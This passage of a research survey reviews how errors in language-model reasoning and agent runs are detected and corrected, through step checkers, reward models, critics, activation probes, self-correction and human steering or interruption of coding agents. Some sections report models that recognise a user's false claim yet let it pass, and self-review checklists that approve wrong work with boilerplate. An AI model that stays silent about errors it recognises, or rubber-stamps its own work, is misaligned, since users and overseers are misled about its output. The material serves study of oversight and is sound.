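For the last column, the experimenters ran the same detector over the finished answers from the unchecked runs, without changing them. This let them compare answers with detectable errors across the checked and unchecked runs. Accuracy rose on flagged answers and stayed level on the rest, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement. The overall gain is roughly the flagged share times the gain on flagged answers. For Qwen3-30B that is 0.53 × 10.2, or 5.4 points, close to the measured 5.6. About 82% of this model's gain came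 from problems it solved in one, two or three of four other attempts, so it evidently had the ability to solve them but made slips.

Many of the alarms concerned answers that would have come out right anyway. The detector flagged at most 72% of any model's wrong answers. Qwen3-30B was wrong 37.6% of the time without checking, so at most 27% of its answers were both wrong and flagged. More than half of its answers contained a flagged line, so at least a quarter of all its answers were right despite containing one. The model must have corrected its own mistake in some of these, and the alarm was probably false in others. Accuracy still rose, so the useful interruptions outweighed any harm from the needless ones.

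The share of wrong answers with a detectable violation ranged from 22% to 72%, depending on the model. The checker tests each equation separately, so it can't detect a misread problem, a bad strategy, an error in prose, or a correct calculation from a false premise. The decisive error in the revenue run is of the last kind, and step 3 contains no equation. Intervention corrected only 21% to 51% of the wrong answers with a detected violation, and a second attempt without any correction would have fixed some of those anyway.

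### How a process reward model gets its labels

When no program can check a step, a learned critic has to judge it. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a process reward model that reads the question and the steps so far, then gives a probability that the latest step contains no error. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a solution with three steps at 0.9 each scores 0.73. To use the model as an alarm, a developer has to choose the probability below which a single step is flagged.

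The first large sets of labels came from people. In 2023, labellers employed by Lightman and colleagues marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. In the second phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

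*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with an automatic procedure, which later work widely adopted. A model receives the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label for the step. This takes a lot of computing, since a 32-step solution needs 256 continuations at eight per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a faster method that uses binary search to find the first error. The search tests the middle step first. If some continuations from there succeed, it looks in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A 32-step solution then needs five tests instead of 32, provided that no continuation from the first error onward reaches the right answer.

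A label of this kind measures whether the sampling model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. If the model reads the false line 5x = 6x − 7, corrects it and still answers 14, the line gets a good label. A sound step towards a difficult proof can get a bad label because the model is unable to finish the proof. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from sampling were noisy and often put the error in the wrong place. Its remedy was to keep a solution only if sampling and a language model acting as judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of 860,000 examples. A critic trained on these examples located errors much better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

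For a corrector, a label based on continuations has the advantage of coming closer to predicting whether the run will recover. But the prediction applies to the model that wrote the continuations, which may be stronger or weaker than the one producing the current run.

Even careful labels can differ on where the first error lies. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, counts a missing justification only if it undermines the solution. Across three training checkpoints, the number of flags the *LeanPRM* critic raised before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The difference in convention is a plausible cause, but the paper did not test it.

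### General critics on hard mathematics

A general critic is a language model that is prompted, but not specially trained, to judge steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares such critics with process reward models on recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The main score is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on incorrect work, so a critic that accepts everything scores zero.

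Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the new problems. GPT-5, given only instructions, scored 69.7 on the new problems. Not all general critics did well, though. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on the new problems.

The weak critics accepted almost every step, including wrong ones. A corrector built on such a critic would rarely disturb a sound run or help a faulty one. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight critic, approved a general claim about polynomials that the solution had proved only for a single input. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging steps, so newer models should do better.

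More time to reason also helped. The score of gpt-oss-120B for labelling steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement over a single judgement. Longer reasoning is a problem for live correction, because either the run has to wait for the critic or the next few steps go ahead before the critic finishes. GPT-5's score for locating the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it had to judge every step instead of just naming the first wrong one, though some weaker models did worse when they had to judge every step.

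### Judging the steps of an agent

A step in an agent run can be useless without being wrong. For example, a search that finds nothing may rule out a possibility or just waste time. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore has three labels, helpful, neutral and harmful, which people assigned to 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. After a harmful step, every step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the error or moved to a separate part of the task.

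Twenty language models then tried to reproduce the human labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on, matched them on 81.6% of steps. A corrector needs to know where the first error occurred, and the model identified it, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The step-level figure is higher because, once a run has gone badly wrong, a model can score well by marking every later step as wrong.

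Fan and colleagues analysed two models' mistakes in detail. Both models tended to call steps helpful and had the most trouble with neutral ones. The value of an exploratory step often depends on what the agent later does with the result, and a live critic has to judge the step before that happens. Harmful steps made up 14.0% of steps in successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and 8.0% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. An alarm can therefore correctly flag a harmful step in a run that would succeed without intervention.

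Other tests of tool-using agents had similar results. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) found that larger and more capable models were better at judging individual steps, as in mathematics. *ParaRecover* (2026) put agents into runs where tool calls had already gone wrong and graded how well they diagnosed and repaired the problem. Mainstream models had average scores below 70, and errors spread over several turns were harder for them. Yet every model's plans still completed more than 89% of the tasks, so a check on the outcome would have shown little of this weakness.

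Training on a fairly small set of labelled runs can improve a critic. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, and its agreement with the human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

### Comparing an action with past runs

Agents that do similar tasks every day leave a record of what tends to go wrong. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses such a record to judge an action before the agent carries it out. The method turns past trajectories into a graph in which each node is an action and each link holds what the agent observed between two actions. A neural network trained on this graph sorts the proposed action into categories that include a repeated action, an illegal action, and an action whose precondition the agent hasn't met. If the network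 predicts an error, the agent receives a warning that names the problem but not the right action, and then chooses again.

The main advantage is that the warning comes before the action is executed, so there is nothing to undo. Zheng and colleagues tested the system with three small models in four simulated environments, covering household tasks, text games, science experiments and travel planning. The network correctly categorized between 62% and 93% of actions and usually outperformed text classifiers and general critics. Its warnings improved the agents' pass ratio by an average of 14.69%.

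That average is hard to interpret for two reasons. In the travel environment, passing means only that the agent delivered a final plan. Warnings from much less accurate checkers also helped in most cases. In the science environment, GPT-4o judged only about a third of the actions correctly, but its comments still helped the agents. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a checker's analysis can be useful even when its label is wrong. Another possibility is that any prompt to reconsider helps such small models.

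The method also needs labelled runs, which a team with a new kind of task won't have. It probably wouldn't have flagged the error in the revenue case, because reading a log and then opening the code is a familiar pattern. The agent's mistake was in what it concluded from the log.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a school mathematics problem correctly. They recorded the activations just before each new step and just before the final answer.

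In the first steps, right and wrong solutions looked almost the same. Probes on those steps reached an average AUC of 0.63, where AUC is the chance that the probe rates a random wrong solution as more suspect than a random right one, and 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the last step and the moment before the answer reached 0.87. The signal was therefore strongest near the end, when little of the run was left to save. The same probe did worse outside the original task setup, scoring 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general-knowledge questions, and 0.60 on the original problems when the model could lay out its answer freely.

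Running a probe takes almost no computation, and Sun and colleagues used theirs to decide when to intervene. Adding a phrase such as "let me double check" to every solution cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points because it disturbed answers that were already right. Intervening only on the 12.3% of solutions that the probe flagged removed nearly all this damage. With this restriction, the most successful intervention, an added marker that opens another reasoning step, raised accuracy by 0.91 percentage points. It fixed 26 of the 90 flagged solutions that were wrong and spoiled 14 that were right. The net gain of 12 is small for a test of 1,319 problems, and judging by the percentages, more than 40% of the flagged solutions were already right.

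A second method changes the model's activations. Sun and colleagues averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step to obtain an ideal path. When a new solution strays too far from that path, the system moves the activations back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, and at least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right. The method made almost no difference on problems of five steps or fewer. These results come from one small model family, and the method assumes that correct solutions follow similar paths, which is less likely in open-ended work. It also requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial models can't apply it.

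### False alarms over a whole run

A checker that runs at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it does so on 2% of sound steps, independently each time. A faultless run of 50 steps then finishes without an alarm with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the checker interrupts about 64% of such runs.

Suppose a checker runs after every step of a 50-step run and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct steps. If 30 of 100 runs contain a real error, and the checker catches 24 of them, it will also interrupt about 45 of the 70 faultless runs. Almost two thirds of the 69 runs with an alarm therefore needed no help. To interrupt only 5% of faultless runs, the false-alarm rate per step would have to fall to about 0.1%. Checking less often also helps, since five checks per run at the 2% rate would interrupt only about 10% of faultless runs. These estimates assume that false alarms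 occur independently. In practice they tend to cluster, because a run with one unusual feature may set off the checker repeatedly. The share of runs interrupted is therefore usually lower than estimated, and a developer has to measure it on whole runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for the whole run. The method takes the scores from any critic and computes, after each step, how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones. It then finds the highest value that each of a set of past successful runs reached, and uses these to set a threshold that only the permitted share of successful runs would ever exceed. Using the highest value from each run allows for the number of checks. With the paper's settings, limiting that share to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, and a few hundred runs in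 all gave good results. The limit is guaranteed only as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

On HotpotQA, with a generous limit of 40%, a simple threshold on the critic's score caught 84% of failing runs but interrupted 60% of successful ones. The new method caught 78% and interrupted 31%. A better threshold can't make up for a poor critic, and the response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. When Sadhuka and colleagues stopped the flagged runs on a set of mathematics problems, they used 16% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The stopped runs had no chance to recover, whereas the models that Elimelech and colleagues interrupted could continue.

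### Why the failure appears long after its cause

Even a justified alarm may point to the wrong step. *Error Trace Regression*, a method for analysing failed runs, starts from a case where a planning error at step 3 corrupts an agent's memory and tool calls for fifty steps before anything visibly fails. A checker that judges each step on its own may find nothing wrong with any step in between. The evidence against the early step may also appear only later. In the revenue run, the sum that rules out currency conversion isn't available until step 4.

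When something does fail, the failure is often a symptom of an earlier mistake. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives an example with three cooperating agents. The first agent changes a data format, which makes the second agent's request to another program fail, and then the third agent's verification fails too. Repairing the request would leave the wrong format in place.

Root-cause localization is the search for the step that caused a run to fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of this step as the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned failure into success, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones went well. Finding it is difficult because failed runs contain many other errors. In 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, or about 7.6 per run. Excluding the root-cause error in each run, the agents later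 repaired 62% of the errors, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect, such as a miscount that no later step used.

TrajDebug, by Qi and colleagues, first looks for statements that conflict with the instructions, an earlier result or another statement in the same step, and it has to quote both sides of each conflict. It then groups errors about the same fact and checks whether the agent resolved them and whether they had a lasting effect. Finally, a language model picks the decisive step from the errors that remain.

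One TrajDebug case is a 49-step conversation about an airline booking. The customer has $200 to spend on an upgrade, and the airline's policy requires the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. At step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, for $152. The change then fails because the system charges for both flights. The agent blames the payment method, tries another gift card, proposes splitting the payment, and then hands the customer to a human. TrajDebug found nine errors in this run, including a forgotten $30 insurance fee at step 13, and picked out the offer at step 25, as the annotators had. A live corrector that reacted to the failed payment would have helped the agent pay for an upgrade that the policy forbids.

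Such successes are still the minority. Across seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug identified the exact step in an average of 34.1% of cases, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain instruction. It reached 52.8% on customer-service runs of about 29 steps, but only 24.4% on software runs of about 120 steps. People also find the longer runs hard, and in 24 of 110 software runs, no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Qi and colleagues left those runs out of the test.

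*Error Trace Regression* scores steps by how far they depart from a reference set of healthy runs. It reports a sensitivity (the share of true root causes found) of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability that the model gave to each step. This figure isn't comparable with TrajDebug's because sensitivity doesn't count the steps a method wrongly flags. *SIRCA* (2026) traces a user's complaint back through the run, then has a language model assess possible repairs without running the agent again. This suits systems such as telephone networks, where a replay may be impractical.

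A live checker has a harder job than these methods, which all work on runs already known to have failed and can mostly read them to the end. Diagnoses from these methods can still help the next attempt. Qi and colleagues reran failed tasks with advice from TrajDebug, and average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model simply asked to find the decisive error raised it to 87.3%, so the more exact diagnosis added little. Some tasks would also have succeeded on a second try without advice, but the comparison had no group that tested this. The diagnosis mattered more when the advice had to carry over to different tasks, where lessons from TrajDebug raised success by 5.7 points on average, compared with only 0.3 for lessons from the simple request.

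## When a model can correct itself without outside help

The critic that needs the fewest extra resources in a running system is the model already doing the work. It has the whole context and needs no labelled runs. To correct itself, it has to detect an error, find the step where it began, and repair that step. In the revenue run, the agent could work out at step 4 that the orders in pounds are too small to explain the gap, and still attribute the error to its comparison at step 2. It could also return to the right step, reread the log, and misread it again.

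### Noticing, locating and repairing

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) tested each model on 500 school mathematics problems and measured separately how often it recognised its errors and how often it repaired them. GPT-3.5 solved 332 problems. When asked about its 168 wrong solutions, it recognised 137 as wrong but repaired only 45. DeepSeek made 30 errors, recognised 17 and repaired 5. The recognition figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that readily calls any solution wrong would also score well.

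Tyen and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models of the time were poor at finding a mistake in a line of reasoning but could repair it once told where it was. In Li's results, however, a hint about the location raised DeepSeek's repairs only from 5 to 8, too small a change to mean much, while GPT-3.5's fell from 45 to 26. GPT-3.5 may have fixed the marked step but kept the faulty plan behind it.

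*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given a reference solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could locate errors in their own reasoning when they wrote it as a series of separate thoughts. But in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, models often repeated a mistake even after catching it.

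### Asking for another look

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly. After one request to review its answers, it had 183 right. The paper didn't report which answers changed, but Reitich (2026) calculated the possible range in *Correction and Corruption*. Because only 9 answers were wrong at the start, GPT-4 must have corrected between 0 and 9 of them and changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

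In a second condition, the experimenters used the answer key to have GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers. It corrected four of the nine, raising the total correct to 195. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its errors when something else identified them. One likely reason for the losses in the first condition is that a request to reconsider suggests that something is wrong.

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) measured both effects in newer models. In each round, the model receives the question, its previous answer and an instruction to refine it. The error introduction rate (EIR) is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong in the next round, and the error correction rate (ECR) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. For a single round of self-revision, EIR is the disruption rate d and ECR is the recovery rate r.

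Liu and Meng treat an answer as either correct or incorrect, so the two-state calculation from the section on spreading errors applies, with EIR as the error rate and ECR as the repair rate. If these stay constant at the 2% and 20% used there, repeated rounds move accuracy towards a limit of about 91%, so a model that starts at 60% will improve and one that starts at 95% will get worse. Cutting the EIR to 0.5% raises the limit to almost 98%. Liu and Meng derive a break-even condition from the same quantities.

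The researchers tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general reasoning questions. The table shows the per-model results from their abstract.

| Model | Change in accuracy after self-correction | Error introduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +3.4 points | below 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.6 points | about 0.2% |
| o4-mini | no change | below 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6.2 points | 2% |
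| GPT-4o-mini, told to verify first | +0.2 points | 0% |

GPT-5 and the remaining models lost accuracy. Liu and Meng conclude that self-correction is safe only when the EIR is below about 0.5%. Seven models are a small sample for setting that threshold, but the experiment with GPT-4o-mini supports the explanation behind it, because only the prompt changed. The new prompt stopped the model from introducing errors but barely increased the number it corrected. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the ECR probably requires training.

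In practice, the rates change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still under review. Part of this decline must be a selection effect, since the easily recognised right answers leave the loop first. Models also correct the easiest errors first. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a method of checking mathematical solutions forwards and backwards, reports that the first two checks produced 84.6% of the total gain.

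### Backtracking without being asked

Many of these findings come from models that weren't trained to reason at length. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and their traces often contain a "wait" followed by a return to an earlier line. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested fourteen open-weight models without reasoning training by planting identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own output. The models could correct an error in the user's message but often left the same error alone in their own output. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%.

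Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed but lacked a prompt to use it. Tsui also reports that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning did not have the blind spot. However, every test case contained an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how "Wait" affects a correct run. When Sun and colleagues added similar phrases to every solution, many right answers became wrong.

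Reasoning models were also among the first to gain from explicit self-criticism. The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism* describes a test in which o1-mini usually improved its answers, while most of the other models made theirs worse. But once a model has checked its work in its reasoning trace, an extra round may have little left to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that added self-correction methods took a lot of time and helped reasoning models little. GPT-5's losses in Liu and Meng's test show that asking for another correction can still do harm.

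Agents also backtrack on their own. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them with no help beyond seeing the results of their actions. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

When an agent visibly recognised its error, it usually did so within about a step. The time from error to recovery varied much more, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but a maximum of 78. In 172 cases, the agent recovered with no sign that it had recognised the error.

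Partial recovery helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They take this as a sign that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair, but it could equally mean that some types of error are easy to repair every time. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of models that repair their own programs, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task.

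### Checklists that approve everything

If models sometimes fail to check their work, a developer might tell them to do so at regular intervals. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models without reasoning training. After every third step, the model had to go through five points: the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction, and whether to continue. Each model attempted 60 problems in areas that included mathematics, logic, software repair and household planning.

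The checklist did not beat the better of two simpler methods in any area scored. It changed the final answer in one of the 60 Qwen runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of the Llama runs. Huang examined 100 of Qwen's reviews and classified 90 as boilerplate, along the lines of "no contradictions, on track, continue". Eight identified a real problem or led to a change of course. Llama often skipped the required format, and in 23% of its runs it repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space.

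Huang then tried 24 ways of having a model verify answers, some of which used tools or a second model. The verifiers accepted between 76% and 98% of wrong answers. These rates are not a reliable guide to current reasoning models, because the two models tested date from 2024 and solved only about a fifth of the problems. When the system had the models write Python programs for the mathematics and finance problems and then ran them, the average score rose to 28.0%, from 18.7% for the best earlier version of the system.

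### Recognising a false claim and letting it pass

A model may also recognise an error and say nothing. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contain a false claim, such as one to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech for the theory of relativity. (He won the prize chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect.) They presented each claim first on its own and then inside a routine task that included background about the user, a required output format, and an instruction that discouraged extra comments.

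GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims in isolation but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant of the eight models, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%. The suppression rate, which is the share of claims corrected in isolation that a model accepts inside a task, ranged from 19.3% to 89.6%. Single requests probably fail less often, because the experimenters tried up to ten versions of each task and appear to have counted a claim as suppressed as soon as the model accepted it in one version. Some corrections were also missing because the models followed the instruction not to add comments.

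The errors in this test came from the user. An agent's own early conclusion may have a similar effect, because later steps treat it as part of the task. By step 4 of the revenue run, the agent is searching for the fault in the conversion code and no longer considering whether there is one.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of Qwen3.5-9B. They used 134 claims that the model corrected in isolation but accepted inside a task, and compared the two conditions layer by layer.

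1. At the words of the false claim, the activations were almost identical in both conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Claims that surprised the model in isolation, in the sense that it gave their words a low probability, also surprised it inside a task.

2. In the early layers, the position from which the model starts its answer paid only about 0.6 times as much attention to the claim when a task surrounded it.

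3. In the middle layers, from about 11 to 23, the activations at that position separated clearly into those that led to a correction and those that led to compliance.

4. In the late layers, attention to the claim rose to between 2 and 2.3 times its level in isolation, but the model usually still complied.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but suppresses the correction when it selects a response. The first finding does not establish this, because it shows only that the task hardly changes how the model represents the claim. The model would also assign a low probability to a true but unusual sentence. The model's correction of the claim in isolation is better evidence that it detects the error.

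Their stronger remedy intervenes in the middle layers. They average the difference between the activations for correction and for compliance, scale the result to length 1 to get a direction d̂, and add it while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + α·d̂,

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and α sets the strength. On the 134 suppressed claims, the correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, whereas an added instruction to check facts achieved only 20.5%. The cost was high. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

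A second remedy finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, and adds their average activation at the last layer. It corrected 32.8% of the claims and did not lower the test score. The main comparison did not measure how often either remedy makes a model object to a true claim. Both remedies need access to the model's activations.

### Whether a second look can add anything

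*The Mirror Loop*, a forum post, argues that reflection without outside evidence predictably stalls. A sound argument about information supports this. A model's answer depends only on its context, its parameters and chance, so rereading the answer can't supply a fact about the world that the model didn't already have. If the agent in the revenue case had never opened the log, it couldn't have learned about the skipped file by reflecting.

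But a model doesn't draw every conclusion from its context in one pass. Similarly, the number 8,051 determines its factors, but few people can see at a glance that it equals 83 × 97. Once someone proposes those factors, a single multiplication confirms them. In the revenue run, the log with both warnings was in the context from step 3, so a second reading could have corrected the diagnosis.

*BiVerify* shows that further checking can greatly improve accuracy. Its checks corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. These figures imply that the checks corrected about 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 4% of the right ones. Checking in both directions corrected 51 more answers than forward checking alone, without spoiling any more. But checking uses extra computation, so a fair test has to compare it with using the same amount of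 computation for fresh attempts and a majority vote. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* recommended this comparison in 2023.

Self-correction suits tasks where an answer is easier to check than to produce because it contains everything needed to verify it. In the Game of 24, finding an expression that equals 24 can take a long search, while checking one takes three operations. Answers that divide into independent parts also suit self-correction, according to *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey. For example, a model can check a list of ten towns that supposedly lie on the Danube by answering a separate question about each town. The survey found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks.

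A language model may not be good at checking solutions, even where checking is easier in principle than solving. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this on formal reasoning and planning problems in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. Models that criticised their own solutions often did worse than with ordinary prompting, while a reliable external verifier improved the results substantially. A model may judge whether a solution looks right, using the same associations that produced it, instead of carrying out the short procedure that makes checking easy.

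A competition problem in Huang's tests shows how a mistake can survive review. The task is to write every decimal with a repeating block of four digits as a reduced fraction, count the distinct numerators, and give the last three digits of the count. Each decimal is a fraction over 9,999. A tempting shortcut is to count only the numerators that share no factor with 9,999, which gives a count of 6,000 and an answer of 0. Qwen2.5-72B made this mistake when it answered directly, when it alternated reasoning with actions, and when it criticised and revised its own work. It also wrote three short programs for the problem, two of which went through all the fractions and printed the correct answer, 392.

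The programs came from the same model and used no outside facts. They succeeded because listing the fractions doesn't depend on the false shortcut. Repeating the same method will often expose a random slip, since the slip is unlikely to recur, but to catch a mistake that comes from a false belief, the model needs a method that doesn't rely on that belief.

Using a different model as the checker is another way to avoid a shared blind spot. Huang takes the failure of the second-model verifiers as evidence that shared errors were not the cause, but models trained on similar text can make many of the same errors. A different model also adds its own errors. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. Llama corrected 32 of Mistral's 81 wrong answers but got 114 of the 419 problems Mistral had solved correctly wrong.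 With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of Llama's 327 wrong answers and replaced 10 of its 173 right answers with wrong ones.

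## What people notice and correct while a system is working

A person can give a model a fact that was never in its context. The analyst in the revenue case may remember that the import dropped a file in February too, and one sentence about it could redirect the agent. But the analyst has to notice the agent's mistake and correct it before the agent acts on it.

### Ways of stepping in

Software agents usually offer several channels for a correction. The table applies them to the revenue run.

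| Form of correction | In the revenue run | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The analyst rejects the edit at step 5. | Seeing that a plausible edit is wrong |
| Reviewing a plan | Before the work starts, the analyst asks for a comparison of order counts as well as totals. | Foreseeing where the work could go wrong |
| Interrupting | The analyst stops the agent as it prepares to write to the database at step 7. | Watching at the right moment |
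| Sending a message during the run | During step 4, the analyst writes that the import skipped a file. | The current action being harmless |
| Editing the shared work | The analyst takes the second conversion out of the code by hand. | The agent learning that the file has changed |
| Answering a question | The agent asks which of the two warnings matters, and the analyst tells it. | The agent being unsure enough to ask |

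After step 3 the agent treated its diagnosis as certain, so it would probably never have asked. A person can also take over a robot's controls, and engineers can later use recordings of these takeovers as training data. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of agents into monitoring in real time, steering, and auditing after the fact, which comes too late to help the run being audited.

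According to GitHub, a person who rejects a permission request in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can tell the agent why in the same place. Direct edits can also reach an agent. When a file the model has already read changes on disk, Claude Code adds a note about the change to the context, according to Anthropic.

A user can also give the agent evidence. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a guide to Claude Code's controls, describes a prefix that runs a command directly and adds its output to the conversation. The analyst could count the orders this way and let the agent see the mismatch. If the agent is busy, the command waits until the agent finishes its reply, so a plain message would arrive sooner.

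### Queueing, steering and stopping

Agent products divide a conversation into turns. A turn starts with a user's message and ends with the agent's reply, and it may contain dozens of tool calls. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*, part of the manual for a code editor, describes three ways to send a message during a turn. A queued message waits until the current response is complete. With a steering message, the editor lets the current tool call finish, then ends the response so that the agent can process the message. The third option cancels the current request and sends the message right away.

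According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on its Copilot agent, the software holds a steering message until just before the next request to the model, then inserts it into the conversation as a new user message. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the front of the ordinary queue. Steering therefore has no effect on a tool call already under way. If the analyst sent a steering message while the agent was writing to the finance database, the message would reach the agent after the false figures were in place.

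Stopping is faster, but it does not undo completed edits or commands. In Claude Code, the Escape key also cancels the running tool call.

The same word or key can mean different things in different products. In Claude Code, a message typed during a turn appears as "queued", but the model reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish, which Microsoft and GitHub would call steering. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes a separate key for each function, with Enter adding an instruction to the current turn and Tab saving it for the next. Steering is the default in VS Code and queueing is the default in GitHub's developer kit, while Copilot CLI has no separate queue. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a button that moves a queued message into the active turn. Anyone who relies on mid-run messages should find out which request to the model will first include them, though the model may still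 ignore them.

The manuals also advise when to use each option. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track* recommends steering when the agent's current actions are safe but its approach is wrong, and stopping when the next action would be unsafe, destructive or irrelevant. If the agent seems idle or blocked, the guide advises checking whether it is waiting for an answer or an approval. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests abandoning the turn if the direction has to change a lot. GitHub gives no measurements to support this warning, but the warning is consistent with the evidence that a cluttered context does harm.

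### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

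The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing one, and so seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to correct it. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action. The people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to continue, so the figures do not show how any one person changes.

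Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply missing context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

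The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It paused less often to clarify a vague request (13%), obtain credentials or access (12%), or get approval (11%). None of these five reasons is doubt about a conclusion already reached. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or pause at the wrong moments.

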